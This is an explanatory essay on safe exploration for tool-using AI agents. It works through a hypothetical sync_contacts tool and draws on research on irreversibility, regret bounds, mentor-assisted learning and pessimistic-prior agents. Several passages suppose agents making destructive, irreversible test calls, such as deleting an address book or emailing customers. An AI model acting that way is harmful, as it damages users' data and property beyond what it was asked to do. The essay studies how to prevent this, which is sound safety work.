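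In the forest example, the information comes from research that leaves the trees standing. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. With dependent learning, the information comes only from development, as when an oil company must drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. Irreversibility is then a weaker reason to wait, because one learns nothing by waiting. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for delay can disappear altogether when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

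A live test call is dependent learning, and two questions that Fisher and Hanemann ask about such learning apply well here. The first is whether development is the only way to get the information. Often one can't be sure without looking for alternatives, which for sync_contacts include reading the source code, asking the administrator and testing on a copy of the address book. The second is how much development is needed. If a little is enough, a small irreversible step, such as drilling a single well, may provide the information with little damage.

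The second question is about exposure. Testing with one invented contact instead of forty real ones limits the damage if the tool sends an invitation to each new contact. But a tool that treats its input as the master list does all of its damage even when given a single contact. With such tools, a smaller test looks safer but doesn't lower *q*. Developers have better ways to lower exposure, such as sandboxes.

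Salanié and Treich (2009) show in *Option Value and Flexibility* that the economists' clear rule in favour of keeping options open holds only when a decision cannot be reversed at all. If it can be reversed at a cost that rises smoothly, the prospect of better information can push today's choice towards or away from flexibility. The argument for waiting is therefore fairly solid for a test call that deletes data for good, but for one that starts a subscription with a cancellation fee, the agent has to compare the actual costs.

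### Where the model strains

An agent facing an unfamiliar tool doesn't know *p* or *L*. Counts of irreversible tools, such as Waghmare and Sufi's, help only a little, because an irreversible action isn't harmful when the user wants it, as when a tool sends an email the user asked for. The agent needs to know how likely a tool is to do damage that its description doesn't lead the agent to expect. Reinforcement learning theory explains precisely why an agent with no prior knowledge of that likelihood cannot be sure of avoiding permanent mistakes.

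A small chance of a very large loss makes this worse. Suppose a harmful sync_contacts has a 99% chance of causing $1,000 in damage and a 1% chance of causing $1 million because it uploads customer data to an outside company. The expected loss from a harmful call is then $10,990. If the other numbers stay the same, the value of the faithful sandbox falls from 4.5 to about −45, because it misses one harmful tool in ten and the expected loss from each miss is now much higher. An agent that considered only the $1,000 loss would value the sandbox far too highly.

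Despite this ignorance, an agent can compare testing with acting more reliably than testing with refraining. If a test has almost no downside, the agent only needs to judge whether *d* is larger than *q*, and *p* and *L* drop out. So it can often rule out a pointless test without knowing how dangerous the tool is, but it needs some idea of the stakes to decide whether a good test justifies a real call.

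The assumption that losses add up is too pessimistic for some tools. Losses do add up when a tool sends invitations, since two calls send two emails, but a tool can delete the same address book only once. Suppose *q* is the chance that a test does all of the damage, that no later call can add to it, and that the test is equally likely to reveal the harm whether or not it does the damage. The live test is then worth −9.0 instead of −10.5, which is still worse than refraining. Under these assumptions, though, a test with no overhead can never be worse than acting.

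False alarms matter less when the benefit is small compared with the possible loss. If the sandbox wrongly flagged a tenth of harmless tools, its value would fall by only 0.95, to 3.55. False alarms would matter more for an agent that mostly made valuable calls to safe tools.

A single test can also serve many later calls. Suppose the agent will use sync_contacts *n* times, and that a harmful tool does its damage silently each time. The exposure of the test is a one-off cost, while the benefits and the undetected losses recur:

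*n*[(1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*] − *pqL* − *c*.

With the original numbers, the live test is worth 4.5*n* − 15, which becomes positive at the fourth call. The unfaithful test is worth −15.5*n*. Repeated use can therefore justify a damaging test that is informative, but it multiplies the losses from trusting a weak one. The calculation also favours sharing results. If a hundred agents each test the same live tool, they take the risk a hundred times to learn what one test could have shown, provided that the tool behaves the same way for all of them and nobody changes it in the meantime.

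In the model, asking a person is a test with *q* near 0, a detection rate that depends on what the person knows, and a cost equal to the value of the person's time. If an administrator would recognise a harmful tool 95% of the time and the interruption costs $2, asking about sync_contacts is worth 9.5 − 2.5 − 2 = $5, slightly more than using the faithful sandbox. If the possible damage were only $10, acting at once would be worth $9 and asking first would be worth about $7.50, so the agent should act without asking.

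In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have agents make this kind of comparison by weighing the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. An agent that instead asked whenever its confidence fell below a fixed threshold would treat the $10 and $1,000 versions of sync_contacts alike. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also counts what an agent learns by acting, since a user can correct a wrong action and the agent can try again. With an irreversible tool, a correction helps only if it comes before the call runs.

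The wording of a question also affects its detection rate. An administrator may check if asked "Does sync_contacts delete entries missing from the list?" but may give a quick yes without checking if asked "May I run sync_contacts?", which leaves the 5% risk unchanged.

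## Why exploration guarantees fail when mistakes are permanent

An agent could use trial and error to learn how likely a tool is to be harmful. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has many algorithms for exploring an unknown environment, with proofs that they eventually do well. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. If some mistakes are permanent, the proofs don't apply, and no algorithm can offer a similar guarantee without extra knowledge or help.

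### Exploring where every mistake is recoverable

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. For sync_contacts, the state might be the contents of the address book and a record of who has received an email. An action is a tool call, and the reward reflects how useful the result is to the user. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. At first the agent doesn't know the probabilities or the rewards, so it must learn them by acting.

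Many algorithms encourage this with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying something unfamiliar. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes one such algorithm, R-MAX, which adds the largest possible reward to every transition the agent does not yet know well. An agent using R-MAX would call sync_contacts early because it knows nothing about that tool.

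This is a good strategy if the MDP is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy. The agent can then try everything, because it can always get back to a good state. A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. For example, the agent is in a trap if an address book has lost its entries and no copy exists.

The standard guarantees limit an agent's regret, which is how much less reward it collects over *T* steps than the best policy would have collected. The bounds depend on the diameter *D* of the MDP. To find the diameter, take the fastest route between each pair of states, measured in expected steps, and pick the slowest of these routes. As *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) explains, the diameter is finite exactly when the MDP is "communicating", the word that researchers on regret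 use for what Moldovan and Abbeel call ergodic. With *S* states and *A* actions, one well-known algorithm has a regret of at most about

*D* · *S* · √(*A* · *T*),

according to *REGAL* (2012), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the slowest recovery in the address-book environment is to have the IT department restore a backup, which takes 50 steps. If it took 5,000 steps, the bound would be a hundred times higher. With no backup, *D* is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret. A better algorithm cannot remove this dependence. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) cites a proof that for every learner there are environments in which regret eventually grows with √*D*.

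An environment can have an infinite diameter without being dangerous, because some states may simply be unreachable. In the video game Breakout, a player who starts with a solid wall can never produce a wall with a hole only in its middle. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, show that algorithms based on optimism waste time trying to reach such states. Their own algorithm gives up on a transition if it has had many chances to observe it and never has. They present it as working in any finite MDP without prior knowledge, but they assume that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out traps. They point out that problems with regular resets meet this assumption. AppWorld has such resets, but a live address book does not.

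### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel wanted agents to explore more as people do. A novice pilot of a model helicopter lifts it slightly off the ground and sets it down again, staying low enough to land safely at any moment. To formalise this, they give the agent a home state and a set of beliefs, which assign a probability to each way the environment might work. The agent follows an exploration policy until somebody recalls it at an unpredictable moment. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

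E[Pr(the agent reaches home from the state where the recall finds it)] ≥ δ.

E averages over both the agent's uncertainty about the environment and chance events. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require δ = 1, because there is almost always a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system.

For a test of sync_contacts, home could be the state before the test, with all 412 entries in place and no emails sent. If the agent is 95% sure that the tool adds an entry the agent can delete, and otherwise expects the tool to wipe an address book that has no backup, the test is 0.95-safe. The definition depends on what the state includes. A server log may record the test forever, which would make an exact return home impossible, so someone has to decide that the log entry doesn't matter but an email to a customer does. The definition also ignores the size of the loss, so a 5% chance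 of permanently losing one contact gives the same δ as a 5% chance of permanently losing all of them.

Finding such policies is hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Their proof starts from the standard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. They build an exploration problem in which each possible environment corresponds to one assignment, and the agent can get home only if that assignment satisfies every condition.

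They therefore use a stricter constraint that a computer can check efficiently. It replaces the many possible environments with a single average one, and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain. The penalty is needed because averaging can make a bad plan look safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance, by the agent's estimate, that an undo call always works, and a 50% chance that it never works. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds appears to be 99.9%. In reality, all ten attempts have the same result, so the chance of getting back is 50%.

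If an action either always works or never does, and its average probability of working is *x*, the penalty is 2*x*(1 − *x*), or 0.5 for this undo call. The estimated chance of return, *v*, then satisfies *v* = 0.5 + 0.5*v* − 0.5, so *v* = 0. This estimate is far too cautious, but it can never be too high, so any policy that passes the check is δ-safe under the agent's beliefs. In their experiments, Moldovan and Abbeel found that the penalty was twice as large as it needed to be. Halving it here would give an estimate of exactly 50%.

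With this constraint, the agent first computes the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of return at or above δ. It repeats both calculations after every step, as it learns more.

The main experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real elevation data. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of at most 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. The researchers used entropy to measure how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps.

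| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover required to have an estimated 98% chance of returning did just as badly when the estimate was based on the average environment without the penalty.

These figures come from one stretch of terrain, and a δ of 0.70 would be alarming for a real rover. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) also notes that the method controls the risk at each step, not over the whole expedition. If each of fifty separate excursions has a 2% chance of ending in a trap, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

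The Mars result also depends on stranded rovers being unable to keep learning, which means that avoiding danger helps a rover explore. An agent that has just emptied an address book can go on to test the next tool, and somebody else bears the loss. A safety constraint would therefore probably not improve the agent's exploration in the same way, but the agent would still need one to prevent harm.

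### Two counterexamples for tool calls

The simpler approach of sorting calls into safe and unsafe ones and forbidding the unsafe ones can fail, because the safety of an action can depend on the policy it is part of. In a small example from Moldovan and Abbeel, two policies begin with the same action, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in an inescapable state. How often the agent visits a state can matter as much as which states it visits.

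Suppose each trial of a login tool has a 10% chance of locking the company's account for good. One call is 0.9-safe, two are 0.81-safe and three are 0.73-safe, so an agent that requires a δ of 0.8 may call the tool twice but not three times. Or suppose a backup tool keeps only the three latest copies. If somebody has just deleted entries by mistake, each test of the tool replaces a good copy with a damaged one, and the third test replaces the last good copy. In both cases, an agent that kept calling the tool because earlier calls were fine would eventually do permanent damage. MCP's hint on whether repeating a call is safe would not help much, because it is a single value for the whole tool.

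In another of their examples, the agent can enter a state that certainly has a way back, but the way back is one of two routes and the agent can't tell which. For example, a tool might archive contacts, with a description that mentions only that users can restore them later. The agent sees two calls that might do this, recover_list and reset_list, but one restores the contacts and the other permanently clears the archive. The agent is certain that an undo exists, yet if the two calls seem equally likely to be the right one, archiving is only 0.5-safe. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works well enough across all the environments the agent considers possible. Trying one call and then the other would be such a policy if a wrong guess did no harm.

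*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's calls before they run, using a hand-written map of which tools reverse which others to identify a candidate recovery path. *POLAR* warns that writing the map by hand does not guarantee that the map is correct, and every new set of tools needs a new one. An unfamiliar tool may not be on the map. Zhai and colleagues similarly define a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1 for each task, which depends on the task's tools and is known before work starts. An agent cannot calculate this ratio while it doesn't know what one of those tools does.

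### Growing a safe set from a safe start

Moldovan and Abbeel guarantee that the agent can get back, but not that it will explore much. Turchetta and colleagues prove both for a more restricted problem. Each state has a safety value that must not fall below a threshold *h*. The agent does not know these values, but it can take noisy measurements of the value at its current state. It knows in advance a small set of safe states and a limit *L* on how quickly the safety value can change with distance.

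These let it judge states that it has never visited. If *l*(*s′*) is a cautious estimate of the safety value at a known state *s′*, then a new state *s* satisfies the threshold whenever

*l*(*s′*) − *L* · distance(*s*, *s′*) ≥ *h*.

For example, if the value at *s′* is at least 6 above the threshold and can change by at most 2 per metre, every state within 3 metres is safe.

A safe state might have no safe exit, so before a visit the agent also checks that it can reach the state from its current safe set and get back to that set through states it has classified as safe. Among the states that pass, it looks for those where a good measurement could enlarge the safe set, and visits the one it is most uncertain about. It then updates its estimates and repeats the process. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores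 everything it could have reached safely, up to a chosen accuracy.

They also tested the method on Martian terrain, in a simulated area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater in one corner. The agent explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without entering the crater. An agent that respected the threshold but didn't check that it could return soon got stuck. Another checked for a return path but ignored the threshold, and it crossed the crater's edge because its map of possible moves assumed flat terrain. The researchers used a less conservative setting than their theorem requires and had to tune the model to the terrain, so the experiment shows that the approach can work but doesn't test the guarantee.

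*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) explains why an agent needs both kinds of prior knowledge. An agent without an initial safe set may fail at its first step, and without regularity it can learn whether a decision is safe only by trying it.

An agent with an unfamiliar tool may have no useful safe set to start from. Leaving sync_contacts alone is safe, but it reveals nothing about what the tool does. The 2016 method also assumes that the agent knows where each action leads. For example, a rover that drives east ends up further east, and only the steepness of the ground is unknown. But an agent tests sync_contacts because it doesn't know where the call leads.

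### Whether tools are smooth enough

The method also requires smoothness, which means similar calls must be similarly safe. This holds for some arguments and fails badly for others, as these invented examples illustrate.

| Argument | Harmless test | Small change | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount to pay | $1.00 | $1.01 | Costs one cent more |
| Recipients | One colleague | Two colleagues | Sends one more email |
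| Mode | "merge" | "replace" | Deletes entries missing from the list |
| Filter for deletion | Surname is "Testperson" | No filter | Deletes every contact |
| Preview | On | Off | Carries out the request |

An agent could start with small amounts and few recipients and increase them gradually, much as the rover moves outward from known ground. Even then, a small increase may have a drastic effect, such as when a payment exceeds a limit and the bank freezes the account. The other three arguments have no intermediate values to try. A test with the preview on gives little evidence of what happens with it off, although the two requests differ by a single word.

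One answer is to measure similarity differently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. In one of its examples, the risk of cancer jumps for any spot on an X-ray over 3 mm. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are then close in size but differ sharply in risk, so a better description of the two cases would place them far apart. According to the paper, the agent only needs to judge how close a new situation is to the ones it knows, without writing out this description.

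This reply is reasonable for familiar tools. A language model has read a lot of software documentation and can probably recognise that "merge" and "replace" are far apart. But that reading doesn't help if a tool's parameter is called arg_2 and takes the values 0 and 1, as it might in a badly documented company system. To know that the two values are far apart, the model would already need to know most of what the test was supposed to reveal. Plaut and colleagues report that without some assumption of this kind, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for an agent that can ask for help.

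Safe exploration also depends on learning about something before acting on it. Moldovan and Abbeel, whose rover measures slopes from a distance, call such learning critical for safety. An agent can learn this way by reading a tool's source code or finding records of earlier calls. These sources show how "merge" differs from "replace", so the agent doesn't have to assume that similar calls have similar effects.

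### Heaven or Hell

A small example shows that an agent with no safe start, no smoothness and no way to look ahead cannot have a guarantee. An early version appears in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0. The agent has no way to know which is which before it chooses, and it cannot undo its choice.

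Suppose the agent picks the first of the two actions with probability *x*. Over *m* steps, its expected total reward is *xm* in the environment where that action is the good one and (1 − *x*)*m* in the other. The lower of these is at most *m*/2, which the agent can expect if it tosses a coin. An agent that knew the environment would get *m*, so the expected regret is at least half of the possible reward in one of the two environments, however large *m* is. Learning doesn't help, because the agent finds out which environment it is in only after its choice has permanently fixed its reward.

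Adding a third option, such as leaving the tool alone for a modest but steady reward, lets the agent avoid hell, but only by giving up heaven without ever learning whether it was available. More generally, Plaut and colleagues argue, an unexplored action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. They divide the ways around this problem into assuming that errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help.

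### The "curiosity killed the cat" theorem

A natural response is to set a weaker standard. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines an agent as asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a given class, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current situation. In the strong version, the gap shrinks to zero, while in the weak version only the average gap over time does. An agent trapped where every action is equally bad still meets this definition, because the definition ignores any past mistakes that led it there.

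Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this modest goal is dangerous. Their theorem covers agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer program could describe, including environments with traps and no resets. They also assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action brings the agent ever closer to receiving nearly the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is certain either to make the event happen or to lose the ability to do so.

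The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it stopped trying some plan after the hundredth attempt, although the opportunity kept returning. The agent could not rule out an environment that had behaved exactly like the real one up to then, but in which the 101st attempt would bring maximum reward forever. In that environment, the agent would never get the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal in every environment, it must therefore make the 101st attempt, and by the same argument the 102nd, and so on.

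Suppose an agent keeps returning to a situation where a certain plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying it. After 100 attempts at the plan, the chance that the agent has survived is at most about 37%, and after 1,000 attempts at most about 0.004%. With endless attempts, destruction is certain unless the opportunity disappears. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary ability to reach that state. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

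The theorem also applies to the event "the agent deletes the address book". An agent that explored in this way would eventually delete the address book unless it permanently lost the ability to do so. Losing that ability would be welcome here, and an administrator could remove it by withdrawing a permission. But this would protect only the address book, and the theorem would still apply to every other event the agent can cause.

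One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though he realised he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have had to jump.

### Prior knowledge and finite tasks

The theorem is about agents that must succeed in every computable environment, and an agent can drop that aim. The results therefore don't imply that an agent that ever makes a test call will eventually ruin something. The idealised agent AIXI gives each computable environment a prior probability, updates these probabilities as it learns, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their theorem.

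In their example, an agent chooses between an action that always gives a reward of ½ and one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action never starts giving 1. Rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, because there is a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the beginning. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.456, so the agent stops trying and never finds out if the action starts giving 1 at step 101.

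An agent that follows its prior in this way is guaranteed that no other agent does better on average under the same prior, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* adds that if any policy can learn to do well throughout a class of environments, the policy that maximises expected reward under a prior over that class can too. Prior knowledge therefore helps by shrinking the class. No policy succeeds in both versions of Heaven or Hell, but an agent that can rule out one version knows which choice to make.

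The guarantee means little if the agent's prior is bad. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic" prior, under which any departure from some arbitrary policy probably leads to zero reward forever. If AIXI starts out 99% sure of this, it expects departing to earn at most 1% of the maximum possible reward. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that, and never sees evidence against its belief. A tool-using agent might likewise go on copying contacts by hand for years because it assumed that every unfamiliar call would be disastrous. Leike and Hutter also prove that for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is optimal under some prior.

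More exploration would correct a dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. But according to Cohen and colleagues, this method is one of three that get an agent destroyed or incapacitated. If an agent explores enough to overcome any bad prior, it will also fall into any trap that stays within reach.

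Language models know a lot about software before they see a particular tool. They can be nearly sure that get_weather deletes nothing and that purge_all might delete something. Their tasks are also finite, whereas asymptotic optimality doesn't guarantee how well an agent performs by any particular time. An agent adding forty contacts doesn't need to try everything. Turchetta and colleagues' 2019 method fits such tasks better than mapping everything that is safe, because the agent investigates whether an action is safe only when the task requires it. For sync_contacts, the agent would find out whether the tool replaces existing entries and ignore most other questions about it.

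A small risk of permanent damage adds up over many test calls. If an agent makes ten calls and each has a 0.1% chance of doing permanent damage, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. But developers may run the same agent on thousands of tasks. If a thousand copies each make ten such calls, with independent risks, some permanent damage is almost certain. Together, the copies can come close to the endless attempts in the theorem, even though no single copy explores forever.

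Strong prior knowledge can also leave open the possibilities that matter. A tool that "syncs contacts" might add entries or replace them, and experience with other software makes both plausible. If the agent has no backup, its first call is a small version of Heaven or Hell. An agent that is 95% sure the tool only adds entries can decide whether the risk is worth taking, but it can't guarantee that the call is safe. For that, it would have to rule out the harmful version before making the call, for instance by asking the administrator who set the tool up.

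## Exploring with a mentor, a pessimistic prior or a safe starting policy

An agent that can ask the administrator about sync_contacts no longer has to learn everything by trial. Researchers have proved that such help can make learning possible in environments with traps. Others have proved related results for agents that assume the worst about anything new, or that start with a safe policy to fall back on. Each result requires an extra assumption, and some of these suit unfamiliar tools better than others.

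### Why occasional questions are not enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a sequence of *T* situations. In each one, the agent either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities across all *T* situations. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. In reality one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened, so the agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

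As *T* grows, a good agent's total regret would approach zero, and so would the share of situations in which it asks the mentor for help. The paper's first theorem is that no algorithm can achieve both in general. If an algorithm asks in a vanishing share of situations, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

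The proof places the situations at random on a line and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that faces a million situations and asks about 1,000 of them leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those sections, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Together, these risks leave it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Asking once in every section would solve this example, but as long as questions are a vanishing share of situations, an environment can have more sections than the agent has questions.

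A similar environment would be a company with thousands of unrelated internal tools, each with an undocumented switch that must be set correctly. Learning the right setting for sync_contacts would not help the agent with the next tool.

### When an agent can learn to ask less

The same paper proves that both goals are achievable if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too varied. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough. It means that a learner who is told the mentor's answer after every round can predict the mentor with a limited number of mistakes, however many rounds there are and however the situations are chosen. A finite VC dimension, another measure of variety, is enough if the situations are also fairly random. In the example with sections, both dimensions grow without limit as the number of sections rises.

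The agent must also be able to transfer advice between similar situations, which the researchers call local generalization. Let *μ*(*s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two situations *s* and *s′*,

|*μ*(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − *μ*(*s*, *m*(*s′*))| ≤ *L* · distance(*s*, *s′*).

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do now and copying what the mentor did in *s′*. If *L* is 2 and the situations are 0.01 apart, copying adds at most two percentage points to the risk.

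The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps mistakes rare by predicting the mentor's action. It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that would have answered wrongly. The second limits the harm from each mistake by checking whether the situation is familiar. It finds the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took the action the agent now proposes, and if that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor.

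*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the paper with the X-ray example, extends this result to environments that are never reset and can have infinitely many states. The agent's actions can permanently change which situations it meets later. Regret is now the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus what the agent earns, so acting well after entering a trap doesn't erase the loss from entering it. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than *T*. If an algorithm's regret in the catastrophe problem is *R*, its regret in the new problem is at most (*T* + 1)*R*. Since *R* approaches zero, so does the average loss per step.

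The drawback is the number of questions, which the theorem bounds by roughly *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The bound gives these figures for a million steps, ignoring constants.

| Dimensions | Questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

Answering even 32,000 questions at two minutes each would take a mentor more than 1,000 hours. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they expect that starting the agent with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions. A language model's knowledge of ordinary software might help in the same way, although the proofs don't cover it.

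### What counts as similar for a new tool

When an agent first meets sync_contacts, the rule "ask when the situation is unlike any seen before" is easy to apply. The agent asks its mentor, and makes a test call only if the mentor would. Suppose the administrator replies that the agent should export the address book and then submit the forty contacts with the mode set to "merge". The agent must then decide which later calls this answer covers, which is harder.

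| Later call | Does the earlier answer cover it? |
|---|---|
| Forty other contacts, mode "merge" | Probably |
| Forty contacts, mode "replace" | No, the administrator never chose this action |
| 40,000 contacts, mode "merge" | Doubtful, since the tool may charge for large lists |
| The original call, after an update to the tool | Only if the update left this behaviour alone |
| A call to sync_calendars, mode "merge" | Only if the two tools work alike |

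The algorithm handles the second case well if it treats the two modes as different actions, because it looks only at situations where the mentor took the proposed action. The fourth case is harder because the request is identical, so an agent that compares requests would see no difference. The theorems assume that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation, which here includes the tool's version.

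They also assume that the agent measures distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem. An agent that overestimates a distance only asks an unnecessary question, but if it underestimates one, it may make a destructive call without asking and without any warning. It therefore makes sense to err towards treating tools that can change something as unfamiliar, even though this takes more of the mentor's time.

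### What the mentor has to know

These guarantees only compare the agent with its mentor. If the administrator would have emptied the address book too, an agent that does the same has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues (2024) argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

The person who installed sync_contacts, or its developer, would probably be a better mentor than the user. A second language model could answer within seconds, but if it saw only the description "Syncs contacts", it would also be guessing. Its answer would be more useful if it had the source code.

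The proofs also assume that the answer arrives before the agent has to act, but an administrator may take a day to reply. With most tools, waiting is safe because the agent can leave the tool alone in the meantime. Delay is a bigger problem when waiting does harm, for example when an agent is trying to repair a failing server.

An earlier result, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), requires less skill from the mentor, here called the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability, but may otherwise choose badly. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals it picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every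 hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe, since the advisor avoids traps. If not, the agent lets the advisor act and observes the result.

The advisor only has to be safe, so the agent can eventually do better than its advisor. A colleague who adds contacts correctly but slowly would be good enough. The number of steps the agent delegates grows slowly, roughly doubling when it plans sixteen times further ahead. But the guarantee covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and the agent's list of hypotheses must include the true one. If no hypothesis on the list describes a tool that emails every contact, the guarantee doesn't cover such a tool.

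### Learning when nobody can answer

Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a supervisor for every deployed agent may be impractical. They examine what an agent can achieve alone if it can always abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and doesn't reveal what would have happened if the agent had committed. Committing means following an existing policy that works in familiar situations. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. This reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

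A cautious agent can learn if situations are drawn from one fixed distribution. It commits only within a trusted region around familiar cases, and only where its evidence has not shown that committing is harmful. Its average loss then approaches zero, although learning is very slow when situations have many dimensions.

If every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this, for the same reason as in Heaven or Hell. Suppose an agent faces 100 situations, all at a distance of 100 from the familiar ones, and the reward can change by 1 per unit of distance. Committing might always bring 1, in which case an agent that never commits forgoes 100 in total. It might instead always bring −99, and then an agent that commits even once loses 99.

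Using a familiar payment tool for slightly larger amounts resembles the learnable case. A tool like sync_contacts, with a two-word description and no similarity to tools the agent knows, is closer to the hopeless case. If the agent also has no documentation, no mentor and no safe place for a trial, it can only leave the tool alone or risk causing harm by calling it.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

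Another approach is to make the agent itself wary of anything new. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) does this with a version of AIXI. Cohen also co-wrote the curiosity theorem. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* here is the size of an imagined loss. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it expects little further gain from a novel action, which it believes might bring the loss.

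The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected value. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action instead. If the agent assigns probability *x* to receiving −*L* forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*x*. With *L* = 999, the mentor therefore takes over once *x* reaches 0.2%.

Fear alone would make the agent miss good strategies that its mentors know, so mentors also take control at random times, for periods that slowly get longer. The capability theorem states that at nearly all steps, the agent's prospects are at least about as good as under its best mentor. The number of exceptions in the first *T* steps is little more than *T* to the power 2/3.

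The share of steps that mentors control falls slowly towards zero. If rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, the theorem's schedule puts a mentor in control of about 19% of steps around the millionth step and about 3% around the billionth. These figures count only handovers for learning, not the additional ones triggered by fear. An automated mentor could take control this often, but a human administrator could not.

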